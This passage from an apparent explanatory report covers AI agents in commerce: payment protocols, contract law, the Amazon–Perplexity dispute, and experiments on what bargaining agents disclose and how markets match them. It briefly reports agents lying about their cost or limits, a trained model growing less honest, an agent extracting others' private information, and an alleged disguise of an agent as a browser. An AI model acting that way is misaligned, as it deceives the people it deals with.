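Cards are useless for very small payments. If the agent wanted to pay one cent to look up a shop's stock, the fixed fee alone would be 30 times the price. The web has long had a reserved code for such cases, "402 Payment Required", but no standard way to use it. x402, which launched in May 2025, fills this gap:

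1. The agent requests the data.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment for that amount and repeats its request.
4. The server, or a company it uses for this purpose, checks the signature and the balance and transfers the money on a blockchain.
5. The server sends the data.

In the specification's example, the agent's authorisation is valid for 65 seconds and contains a unique number, so nobody can use it twice. The agent needs no account with the seller. The project reported over 100 million payments within months of its launch, though this count is weak evidence of how much agents spend.

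The signature proves that the holder of a digital wallet's key agreed to the payment, but not that the agent's principal would have agreed. The specification leaves it to developers to set budgets. An agent stuck in a loop that buys a one-cent lookup ten times a second would spend $8,640 in a day, and each payment would be valid. Developers can guard against this by combining the protocols, and AP2 includes a sample in which mandates set the limits and x402 moves the money.

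Work on a general standard for code 402 continues. *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a September draft published through the IETF, the internet's main standards body, would let a website require payment the same way it now requires a login.

### Leaving a record

When an AP2 purchase ends, the shop signs a receipt for the checkout and the payment processor signs one for the payment. Each receipt contains a hash of the mandate it belongs to. If the buyer later complains, an investigator can combine the two mandates and two receipts to see what the buyer approved, what the shop offered and what the agent signed. The shop normally holds only the checkout documents and the payment companies only the payment documents. This protects the buyer's privacy, but someone has to collect both sets. AP2 doesn't yet define an automatic way to do that, and it leaves the dispute process to others.

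| Protocol | What it can prove | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | The agent has permission to use a service | Whether a particular action is wise or wanted |
| A2A | The holder of a known key published this agent card, if the card is signed | Whether the agent can do what the card advertises |
| AP2 | The purchase meets conditions the buyer approved | Whether those conditions match what the buyer wanted |
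| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The merchant may charge up to a set amount for one checkout | What the buyer asked the agent to find |
| x402 | The holder of a wallet key authorised a payment | Who that is, and whether the seller will deliver |

None of these records shows what was in the box. That takes inspection, and often escrow.

### Who has to honour the contract

The law generally treats an AI agent as a tool of whoever uses it. The agent is not a legal person, so unlike an estate agent, it owes no legal duties to a client and cannot be sued. The main US rules predate language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from rejecting a contract merely because a program helped to make it, as long as the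 program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. So if the agent buys the sneakers within its mandate, the buyer almost certainly has to pay.

The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions. With human agents, a principal has to honour a deal if the principal's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. Suppose the buyer tells the agent to spend no more than $150 but signs a mandate for $200. The shop sees only the mandate, so the buyer would have a weak case for refusing to pay $199. If the agent agreed to pay $250, the shop could see that the price was over the signed limit, and the buyer's case would be much stronger. A signed limit therefore protects the buyer better than a private instruction. Courts have had few chances to apply this reasoning to language models.

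Agents' mistakes raise another problem. The 1999 Act lets people undo some errors they make with someone else's program, such as ordering ten items instead of one, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. It has no such rule for errors made by a person's own program. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew to decide whether a mistake could cancel the trades, and it let them stand. This test is hard to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose the price it offered.

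The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) suggests a more suitable test. A party could not rely on an action by the other side's system if the party knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected that action. A shop might therefore be unable to rely on an agent's order for 500 pairs of size 9 sneakers. However, the model law is a template and has no legal force until a country adopts it.

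The person who must honour a contract may still be able to recover the loss from someone else. A buyer could try to claim against the agent's developer, but developers' terms of service often limit such claims. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, not losses from a bad bargain. Businesses are less able to shift blame to their own software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

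Card rules may not help the buyer either. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but the limit doesn't apply to a purchase by someone with actual or apparent authority. A bank could argue that a buyer who signed a mandate had given the agent that authority. AP2 supplies evidence for such disputes but lets payment networks decide who bears the loss.

### Whether a platform may shut out agents

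All of this assumes that the shop is willing to deal with agents. Amazon objected to the Assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The Assistant could log in to a user's Amazon account and shop at the user's request. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the Assistant broke Amazon's terms of service and did not identify itself as an AI agent. On March 9, 2026, a federal district court temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if users had given theirs.

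The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on August 4, 2026. It found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or under a similar California law. Both laws concern unauthorised access to computers, and the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. It then sent the case back to the lower court. Amazon said it disagreed and was considering its next steps, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

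The decision may not protect more independent agents. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the holding rests on the facts presented. The Assistant worked from screenshots of the user's browser and, according to the opinion, "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). An agent that runs on a company's servers and buys sneakers a week after its user left fits that description much less well. Legal protection is therefore strongest for agents that still need a lot of their users' attention.

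The decision also does not require Amazon to serve agents. It concerns two computer-access laws, so it does not rule out claims based on a site's terms of service. A shop can still try to block agents by technical means. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, merchants choose which agents to accept.

Platforms have some good reasons to be selective. Amazon argued that Comet made shopping on its site worse and put customers' privacy at risk, and a shop that can't recognise agents can't apply special checks to them. But a platform that excludes other companies' agents can make it harder for customers to compare its prices with a rival's. Exclusion also creates a problem for every identity protocol described above, because developers have a reason to disguise their agents as long as shops turn away those that identify themselves. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising its agent as an ordinary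 Chrome browser.

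## What agents should reveal when they bargain

Once a seller agrees to deal with an agent, the agent has to decide how much to reveal as they bargain over the price. It needs its principal's reservation price to know which offers to accept, but the other side can take most of the gains from trade if it learns that price. If a used bike is worth $90 to the buyer and $30 to the seller, a seller who learns the $90 figure can ask for $89 and refuse to go lower. The buyer's agent still does better to accept the $1 gain than to refuse and get nothing.

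Silence has a cost too, because two agents that don't know each other's limits may both hold out until the sale falls through.

### Why more information can hurt

The statistician David Blackwell showed in the 1950s that a single decision-maker that reasons perfectly can't lose by learning more, because it can always ignore a new fact and act as before. This argument fails in bargaining, because what one side learns changes what it demands from the other. The buyer of the bike can't ignore the seller's new price. Information can therefore benefit the person who has it and still reduce what the group gains.

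Secrecy causes a different loss. Suppose a seller has a cost of 60 and knows only that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 100. The seller can make one final offer. A price of 80 is accepted a quarter of the time and earns 20 per sale, for an average of 5, and no other price earns more. But buyers with values between 60 and 80 refuse it, so half of the worthwhile sales never happen. A buyer with a value of 70 could make the sale possible by revealing that number, but has almost no reason to, because the seller would then ask for just under 70.

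Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a cleverer rule can't fully solve this problem. They considered two traders whose possible values and costs overlap, so that neither can be sure a sale is worthwhile. If trade is voluntary and nobody outside adds money, no rule can make honesty each trader's best choice and also ensure that every worthwhile sale goes through. With outside money, the buyer could pay the seller's stated cost and the seller could receive the buyer's stated value, so neither could get better terms by lying. For the bike, the buyer would pay $30 and the seller would receive $90, so someone else would have to supply $60.

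### Ten models at three levels of disclosure

Theory doesn't settle which loss is larger when language models bargain. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In the main experiments, each model dealt with copies of itself and was told to maximise its own gain. The researchers kept the markets and rules the same and varied what the agents knew about one another.

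| Setting | Least disclosure | Coarse disclosure adds | Full disclosure adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents swap goods | Own values; both sides' stock | Which good the other side prefers | The other side's exact values |
| Two agents bargain over one item | Own value or cost; the range of possible values | Whether any price would benefit both | The other side's exact value or cost |
| Three buyers and three sellers in an auction | Own value or cost | The order of buyers by value and sellers by cost | Everyone's exact values and costs |

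The main results compare coarse disclosure with full disclosure, so a model doing worse with full disclosure doesn't mean that complete secrecy would have been best.

The table below gives the share of the maximum possible gains that the agents achieved in swaps and auctions. The bargaining score is 1 for an even split and 0 if one side takes everything or the agents don't agree. With the values assumed for the bike, a $65 price scores 0.97 and a $38 price scores 0.46.

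| Model | Swaps, coarse to full | Bargaining, coarse to full | Auctions, coarse to full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% to 85.6% | Rose | 93.6% to 92.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% to 79.0% | Rose | Fell |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% to 90.8% | 0.71 to 0.83 | Fell |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% to 88.4% | 0.77 to 0.57 | 98.9% to 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fell | Rose | 94.6% to 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Fell | 0.71 to 0.17 | 97.4% to 62.1% |

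Exact information can reduce the total gain from a trade. In one case from the swapping game, agent A has two spare units of X, which it values at 5 each, and it values Y at 95. Agent B has two spare units of Y, which it values at 45 each, and it values X at 55. Swapping two for two creates a gain of 200, of which A gets 180 and B gets 20. B could instead demand both units of X for a single Y, which would raise its own gain to 65 but cut A's to 85 and the total to 150. If B knows A's exact values, it can tell that A would still gain from this trade. If B knows only that A prefers Y, it can expect A to like an even swap, but it can't tell whether A would give two for one.

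GPT-6 Sol behaved this way. In markets where B had more to gain from such demands, the average number of counteroffers per negotiation that helped the proposer but reduced the total rose from 0.63 to 1.50. B's share of the maximum total rose by 11.1 percentage points, while A's fell by 22.5. With Claude Sonnet 5, both agents gained from full disclosure because they found better swaps.

Sonnet also had more room to improve than GPT-6 Sol. When the models knew the rankings, Sonnet realised only about 72 percent of the possible gains, while GPT-6 Sol was already near 98 percent. In a harder version with ten goods, exact values raised GPT-5.1's result from 63.8 to 80.4 percent, and nine of the ten models did better with exact values than with rankings. That version used variations on only six markets, but it makes sense that exact values help more when a good trade is hard to find.

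The bargaining scores are harder to interpret, because the sale of a single item creates the same total gain at any price. With full disclosure and six messages, Grok 4.7 reached agreement every time, up from 80 percent, but its score fell because whichever side made the first offer tended to take most of the gain. Sellers got 98.7 percent of it when they went first and 17.4 percent when they didn't. Full disclosure therefore led to more sales but a less fair division of the gains. A principal with many small sales might accept that, since going first in some and second in others would even out the results, but someone selling a house would have more reason to object.

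### How a good trade fails in an auction

The auctions were double auctions, in which buyers submit bids and sellers submit asks. Each auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest ask, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint between its bid and ask if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

Suppose the buyers' values are 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs are 30, 40 and 60. If everyone submits an honest price, the first two pairs trade and gain 60 and 30, for a total of 90. Now suppose the buyers bid less than their values and the sellers ask for more than their costs:

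| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Possible gain | Bid | Ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 50 | Trade at 55 |
| 70 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 55 | No trade |
| 50 | 60 | None | 45 | 62 | No trade |

The traders realise 60 of the possible 90 in gains, or 67 percent. The rule still pairs the right buyers and sellers, but the second buyer's bid is 5 below the second seller's ask, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 30.

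Each trader has a reason to take this risk. If everyone else is honest, the buyer with a value of 90 can bid honestly, pay 60 and gain 30. With full disclosure, it can work out that a bid of 51 would also succeed. That bid would rank second and be matched with the ask of 40, so the buyer would pay 45.50 and gain 44.50. Both worthwhile trades would still go through, so one such bid doesn't reduce the total gain. Trades fail when buyers and sellers both do this at the same time. A buyer who knows only the rankings can't tell that 51 is safe, so it has more reason to bid closer to its true value.

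The models' results fit this explanation. With full disclosure, sellers asked for more above their costs for all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values for nine of the ten. For every model, the pairs formed by the submitted prices could still have produced over 99 percent of the possible gains. The losses came mostly from pairs in which the buyer bid less than the seller asked. They were largest in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a wide margin between the buyer's value and the seller's cost, which gives traders more room to push for a better price. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash did better overall with full disclosure.

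Full disclosure also lowered gains when the buyers were one model and the sellers another. Erdogan and colleagues tried all six pairings of four models, and gains fell in every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

With only 30 auctions for each model and level of disclosure, Sonnet's drop of 1.6 points could be noise. The drops of 30 points or more for Opus and Grok 4.7 are much harder to explain as noise. But each agent submitted one price and couldn't revise it. In a market with several rounds, the second pair in the example could close its gap of 5 after the first attempt failed. The agents also ran at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have made them either more careful about losing trades or better at pushing for a good price.

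### What leaks out in talk

A market designer can withhold a number, but agents that talk may reveal it anyway, as Rowan's agent did with its budget in Project Deal. Talk can also replace some disclosure. When GPT-5.1 agents swapped goods with the least information, allowing twelve messages instead of two raised their realised gains by 30.6 percentage points. With full information, the same change added only 2.8 points.

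An agent's offers can reveal its limit even if its messages don't. Suppose two buyers would each pay up to $90. One bids $40, $65 and $80, while the other bids $40, $45 and $49. A seller who sees the first sequence has good reason to hold out for a higher bid.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, a study led by Yale researchers. They had five models from 2025 (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3) bargain over 600 products listed on Craigslist and Amazon. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 15,000 negotiations in total. Neither side knew the other's reservation price, and for 200 of the products no price could benefit both. Agents made binding offers through one tool and sent messages through another, so a price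 mentioned in a message didn't commit anyone.

As a seller, the most successful model opened far above its cost and then lowered its price gradually. It got both the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of completed deals. The model that conceded most readily as a buyer did worst on both measures. Bergemann and colleagues interpret these results in terms of information: a patient seller uses a series of offers to discover what each buyer will pay, and a buyer that concedes quickly reveals what it will pay.

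With only five models, this link between style and success could reflect other differences in ability. All the agents also had written advice to open aggressively and pace their concessions, so the tournament partly measured how well they followed that advice. Toughness had a drawback in another part of the study, where two small Qwen models trained on example negotiations roughly doubled their share of the gains but closed fewer deals.

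Despite the harm leaks can do, an agent that knows the other side's limit doesn't always get the better deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In trials where only one side knew both reservation prices, the side that didn't know took 58 to 70 percent of the gains on average.

The offers help explain this surprising result. In one scenario, a seller's cost for a kilogram of rice could be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10. A buyer who doesn't know the cost is $1.80 may open at $1.30, while one who knows tends to open higher and concede more. In about two thirds of the trials, uninformed agents opened with a price that the other side could never accept, and this worked in their favour. Informed agents also tended to mislead the other side about their own limits, but doing so didn't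 get them better prices.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found a similar weakness in negotiations over several terms at once. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents described these preferences accurately in their reasoning and often responded to them, but didn't consistently get something they valued in return.

The rules of bargaining also affect how much harm a leak can do. In the rice experiment, both sides made offers at the same time for up to six rounds, so neither could force a final offer on the other. Erdogan and colleagues tested a version in which one side made a single offer and the other replied. Knowing the buyer's exact value raised sellers' gains in all ten models when sellers made the offer, but left them no better off in nine of the ten when buyers made it. A principal should therefore worry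 most about a leak when the other side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Training could make leaks more dangerous. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximise its own profit, and it became a stronger but less honest negotiator. When they trained the buyer and seller together, the pair bargained so aggressively that their total gains fell below those of the untrained model. Opponents can also try to extract an agent's limit. MIT Sloan describes a negotiation contest in which one entry got other agents to disclose private information.

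An agent that lies about its price limit can lose a profitable sale. In one example from Erdogan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was buying an item worth 26.6 to it from Claude Sonnet 5, whose cost was 22.4. GPT-5.1 offered 25, and Sonnet falsely replied that this was below its cost. GPT-5.1 then reasoned privately that the seller's cost was probably above 25, and raised its offer to 26. Sonnet repeated the claim and refused, giving up a profit of 3.6.

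It seems better to give the agent the principal's true limit, tell it to keep the limit private, and have ordinary code block any deal that breaks it. If the agent is instead told that a bike buyer's limit is $75 when it is really $90, it can't reveal the real limit, but it will also refuse a good bike at $80. The blocking code is useful even against honest opponents. In 13 of 270 bargaining runs, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have lost it money, usually after writing that it should refuse. The software blocked all 13. Where possible, only the payment company should see a signed spending limit, since a shop that can read a $200 limit has less reason to offer a discount.

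### Rankings and yes-or-no answers

Agents can often help each other find a deal without giving exact numbers. A tenant's agent could say that the move-in date matters more than the rent, without saying how much more the tenant would pay to move in early. In the experiments with two goods, such a ranking was enough for the strongest models to achieve nearly all the possible gains. It was less useful with ten goods, where agents also had to know how much each good was worth.

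Rankings are harder to obtain in an auction, because someone has to know the traders' values to rank them. Giving exact values to only one side also shifts the gains toward that side. Erdogan and colleagues gave everyone rankings in 15 auctions, then also gave exact values to either the buyers or the sellers. In all four models tested, the side with the extra information got a larger share than when everyone had only rankings.

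Agents bargaining over a single item can disclose less by revealing only whether any price would benefit both sides. How much a yes reveals depends on the recipient's own cost or value. If the buyer's value can be anywhere from 20 to 100, a seller with a cost of 25 learns almost nothing from a yes, while a seller with a cost of 80 learns that the value is between 80 and 100.

Agents that know a deal is possible still have to find a price they both accept. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached agreement in 70 percent of negotiations when it knew only that a deal existed, and in 93.3 percent when it knew the exact numbers. Finding a price is hardest when the range of acceptable prices is narrow. If the seller's cost is 35 and the buyer's value is 41.4, most of the prices the agents might try will fail. When the gap between value and cost was 15 or less, exact numbers raised the bargaining scores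 of all six pairings of different models by 8 to 78 points on a 100-point scale.

A no might be more valuable, since it would save both agents a pointless negotiation. Erdogan and colleagues didn't measure this, because every bargaining pair in their study could have reached a deal. The Yale study included cases where no deal was possible, and in those cases buyers agreed to a losing price at most 0.4 percent of the time and sellers at most 2.3 percent. For agents like these, a no would therefore mostly save time and tokens rather than prevent losses.

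A market that tells agents whether a deal is possible also has to limit how often they can ask. A seller who can keep changing its stated cost can use the replies to find the buyer's limit. Each question can halve the range of possible limits, so seven questions are enough to narrow a range of 80 to less than 1. One way to prevent this is to allow one question per negotiation and hold each side to the number it gave.

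### A mediator that both sides trust

A mediator can use exact values without passing them on. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models in 30 of the two-good markets. A third copy of the model saw the available information and proposed one swap to maximise the total gain. Each agent could privately accept or reject it. With exact values, the mediator got close to the maximum. Exact values were less useful to the agents, who did better with rankings when they bargained directly. With less information, direct bargaining did better than mediation, because the agents could learn from each other's replies while the mediator had only one attempt.

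The mediator's success depended on true values that the researchers supplied. A real mediator would have to ask for them, and each side would have a reason to exaggerate to get a better price. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to mediators too, so privacy alone doesn't solve the problem.

One way around it is to bring in the mediator after the two sides agree on a price. Suppose a buyer needs a web domain quickly for a product launch. Before the price is settled, the seller could use that deadline to demand more. Afterward, the buyer can safely reveal it, and the seller may be willing to speed up the transfer. There is some evidence that people share more at this stage. In a procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang (2020), suppliers knew which project location the buyer preferred. Before the auction, 42 percent of bidders recommended it, compared with 94 percent of winning suppliers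 afterward.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tried this with 344 people who negotiated the sale of a fictional web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 acted as a mediator. It privately interviewed both sides after they reached a deal and then proposed a new one, which replaced the original only if both accepted, as they did 87 percent of the time. Participants who had the mediator also rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. Older negotiation software had much less success with the same idea. In one study of 163 pairs whose deals left room for improvement, only 21 reached a better one. That software relied on preferences people had stated before they negotiated and required them to reopen the bargaining themselves.

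The new proposals rarely changed the price but added other terms, which people's own agreements almost never included. This method can therefore improve a contract with several terms, but it can't do much for a bike sale where only the price is negotiable, since any change that helps one side hurts the other. It also can't help if the two sides never reach a first deal. The bargainers were people playing assigned roles, so the 87 percent figure may not apply to agents, which might know too little about their principals to answer the mediator's questions.

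Both sides also need a reason to trust whoever runs the mediator. Some legal scholars argue that a company can't be loyal to its users when it also owes a duty to its shareholders. Yang and Nyarko reply that this objection is weaker when a mediator serves two people in a single deal and makes no money from their information. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale earns more when the price is higher, so a buyer might reasonably hesitate to tell its mediator the most they would pay.

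## Money, prices and rules for matching trades

A mediator can improve a deal that two agents have already made. In a larger market, each agent first has to find someone to deal with, and this is much harder without money.

### Barter and the double coincidence of wants

Suppose Ana has a lamp and wants a kettle, Ben has a kettle and wants a chair, and Carla has a chair and wants a lamp. No two of them can swap, because a direct swap requires a double coincidence of wants, in which each side has what the other wants. The number of pairs to try rises from 28 with 8 agents to 66 with 12 and 4,950 with 100.

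Faster searching helps less than you might expect from these numbers. Suppose each agent has one good and wants one other agent's good, chosen at random. On average, the whole market then has only about 0.5 pairs of agents who want each other's goods, whether it has 8 agents or 100. Checking all 4,950 pairs among 100 agents would, more often than not, turn up no possible swap. To trade at all, most agents would have to accept goods they don't want and pass them on.

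A numeraire, the one good in which all prices are stated, splits each swap into a sale and a purchase. Ana can sell a lamp to Carla and buy a kettle from Ben, even if Ben doesn't want a lamp. With 100 goods, agents also need only 99 prices instead of 4,950 exchange rates. If all the agents send their quotes to one exchange, the number of quotes grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

Dubey, Sahi and Shubik (2015), in *Money as Minimal Complexity*, compared ways of linking markets by how long it takes to exchange one good for another and how much information is needed to set the exchange rate. They proved that, for more than three goods, only three designs are worth considering. A separate market for every pair of goods takes one step but needs the most information. A ring, in which each good trades only for the next, needs the least information but can take 99 steps with 100 goods.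 A hub with money at the centre takes at most two steps, however many goods there are. The theorem explains why money is convenient, but not how traders come to accept it.

### Barter, IOUs and an exchange

Imas and Krishnan tested whether agents could manage without money. Each agent started with one good, wanted another, and could take one action per round. An agent succeeded if it got the good it wanted.

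| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Barter between pairs | Worked for very small groups, but fewer than half of trades succeeded with 8 to 12 agents |
| A central planner that knew what everyone had and wanted | Slightly better than barter |
| IOUs, or promises to pay later | A few more trades, but IOUs never became money |
| Money and an exchange with bids and offers | Every trade succeeded |

An IOU becomes money when people who don't know the issuer accept it as payment. The models could explain why this would be useful, but they didn't do it. An agent has little reason to accept a stranger's IOU unless it expects others to accept it later, and the first agent to accept one has no evidence that they will.

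The exchange got its perfect score under simplified conditions. Prices stayed fixed in the run with 8 agents, so the agents didn't have to discover them. The exchange also worked without friction, while Imas and Krishnan note that a real one would face shortages of ready money and differences in computing power. In the 8-agent run, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23, or about three each way per agent. At that rate, an exchange with 100 agents would receive about 290 messages and send about 290.

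The experiment also introduced money and the exchange together, so it can't show which mattered more. A central matching program might have succeeded without money. The exchange gave every agent what it wanted, so a complete solution existed. Ordinary code with a list of holdings and wants could have found it by sending each good to the agent that wanted it. The poor result of this one planner is therefore not evidence against planning in general.

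In Imas and Krishnan's experiment, agents did not invent money in the time they had and did much better when someone supplied it. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that agents need institutions designed from above. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) offers some support from a setting with no assigned roles or ready-made market. When agents there had nothing to produce, they talked and managed public provision but made no substantial transfers to one another. This suggests that trade depends on the agents' circumstances as well as on the rules.

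People benefit from designed money too. *Money and Barter in the Field* (Wong, 2025) studied a barter community in Toronto whose platform introduced a token that members could redeem at local shops. When the supply of tokens rose fivefold, total trades rose by about 57 percent. The increase came entirely from trades that used tokens, while barter stayed the same. Members had a reason to accept tokens from strangers because the shops would redeem them. The agents had no such reason to accept IOUs. Agents that work for people can usually spend ordinary money, so their designers don't need to wait for them to invent a currency.

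### Congestion when asking costs nothing

Kiesling's *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* reports that welfare fell by 88 percent when everyone in a simulated market used an agent. The figure comes from a study by Imas and Krishnan, *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, not from the barter experiment that Kiesling also mentions.

That study simulated customers looking for contractors for jobs ranging from mounting a television to repairing a historic staircase. Agents initially helped, because they could infer more about a customer's preferences from free text than a standard form could capture. But when every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests. The share they answered fell from 48 to 2 percent, and net welfare fell by 88 percent.

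If contractors originally received 100 requests and answered 48, they would now receive 500 and answer 10. If they ignored the extra requests, they could still answer 48, or nearly 10 percent of the total. The fall to 2 percent therefore depends on the simulation's assumption about how much capacity a flood of messages uses up. Net welfare also subtracts search costs, which can make a moderate loss look dramatic. If a match worth $10 costs $2 to find, the net gain is $8. If congestion lowers the match's value to $7 and raises the search cost to $6, the net gain is $1, a fall of almost 88 percent. The simulation shows that congestion can erase the benefits of cheap search, but its figure isn't a forecast for real markets.

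Imas and Krishnan then added money and an exchange, so agents could show how strongly they wanted a match without messaging everyone. This recovered most of the lost welfare.

A fee for each message would be a simpler remedy. Suppose a suitable contractor is worth $40 to a customer. If messages are free, the customer's agent gains by writing even to a contractor with a 1 percent chance of being suitable. With a $1 fee, it should write only to those with a chance above 2.5 percent. Ideally, the fee equals the cost one more message imposes on everyone else. Fees favour customers with more money, and contractors who keep them might invite messages they don't intend to answer. Refunding the fee when a contractor doesn't reply would remove that incentive.

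*AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (2025) analyses a similar charge for websites that depend on advertising. Advertisers pay for human attention, and visits by agents dilute it. In the paper's model, a website always does better by charging agents a toll than by blocking them or doing nothing, but tolls could also split the web into areas that only some agents can enter.

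Congestion is less of a problem when one platform holds all the information. Hadfield and Koh distinguish search within a platform, which could find the best match with almost no effort, from search in the outside world, where agents have to contact people. Similarly, in the contractor simulation, central matching did better when each message took a lot of attention, but individual search could do better when messages took little attention, because customers could refine what they wanted as they went.

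Warning agents about crowding may not help if they all react the same way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. One added sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip led the agents to crowd one road and leave the other nearly empty. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. A toll announced in advance could fail in the same way if similar agents all switched to the cheaper road. A toll that rises as each agent commits to a road would give later agents a reason to choose the other one.

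### Bidding for the right to speak

Messages also take computation inside a team, because every agent that receives one has to process it. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents bid to speak. Each agent drafts a message, and a trained network predicts how much it would help the team. The bid is roughly this predicted value divided by the message's length. An auctioneer then picks the messages that give the highest total bid within a token limit.

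Suppose the messages can total at most 100 tokens. Agent A bids 9 for a 60-token message, while B bids 6 and C bids 5 for 40 tokens each. A and B win. The auction charges each winner the value that the other agents lose because of its message. If either winner dropped out, C's message would fit, so each is charged 5, the amount C bid. The charges reduce the agents' rewards during training and involve no real money.

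On a set of school mathematics problems, the auction team answered 96.2 percent correctly and used 6.2 million tokens. The best rival team scored 95.8 percent with 7.5 million tokens, and a team that debated its answers scored 90.2 percent with 22 million. A single agent used only 3.5 million but scored 85.4 percent. When Fan and colleagues removed the charges from training, the auction team's mathematics score fell to 88.3 percent, and its average token use across two tests nearly doubled. The score fell further, to 86.4 percent, when they replaced the predictions of value with simple rules such as message length, so the auction works well only if the bids are informative.

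On a general knowledge test, the agents also stayed silent more often when their budget was tight, 33 to 40 percent of the time compared with 3 to 6 percent under a generous budget. But all of them ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, and they had to communicate because the researchers had split the necessary facts among them. They also shared one goal, whereas a seller's agent that profits from being heard would have more reason to exaggerate the value of its message.

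### Do prices gather what agents know?

Hayek argued that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether prices also combine what AI agents know when they trade in a prediction market. A contract in this market pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no, so its price can serve as an estimate of the probability of a yes.

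Three agents took turns trading against a formula that always offered a price and adjusted it after each trade. No agent had to wait for a partner, so any failure came from the agents' reasoning or trading. In the easy version, they traded on whether a company's sales had passed a target in at least two of three countries. Sales had passed the target in all three, and each agent knew the result for one country.

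The first agent knows that country A passed, so the chance that at least one of the others did is 75 percent, and it should move the price to 0.75. If A had failed, the right price would have been 0.25, so the second agent can infer from the price that A passed. The second agent also knows that B passed, so it should move the price to 1.

In the hard version, the answer was yes only if all three countries had passed, so the last agent had to infer two facts from the earlier prices. In the very hard version, each agent knew the results for the other agents' countries but not for its own, and the answer was yes only if exactly two had passed. All three had passed, so the answer was no. The first two agents should both leave the price at 0.5, and the third has to work out what they would have done if its own country had failed.

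Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, then another 576 in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns show how often the final price was within 0.1 of the truth.

| Version | Median price of the right answer, January | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Almost 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | Almost 1 | 86.8% | 100% |
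| Hard | 0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 0.50 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The medium version, which produced the perfect result, is a weaker test than the easy and hard versions. All three countries had to pass there too, but the last agent knew that its country had failed, so it could set the right price without learning anything from the others. The newer models passed the easy version 81 percent of the time and the hard version 51 percent of the time.

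On the very hard version, newer models mostly replaced confident mistakes with uncertainty. The share of markets that were confidently wrong fell from 30.3 percent for all the January teams to 10.4 percent in April, while the share that ended near 0.5 rose from 37.6 to 66.0 percent. This protects traders from large losses, but an observer learns nothing from a price of 0.5. Human traders have similar limits. In a study of 664 experimental markets cited by Galanis, prices reflected less than half of the traders' private information.

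Letting the agents post public comments made no significant difference to accuracy. In theory, perfectly rational traders don't need comments because they can learn everything from prices. These agents had plenty to gain from honest comments, which would have solved every version, but they were competing for profit and revealed little in the opening rounds. Their public comments averaged 40 words, compared with 84 for their private notes. A prediction market therefore makes sense mainly when the agents' principals won't share information. Even then, its price is more reliable if traders don't have to reason through several layers of what others know.

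### Comparing trading rules

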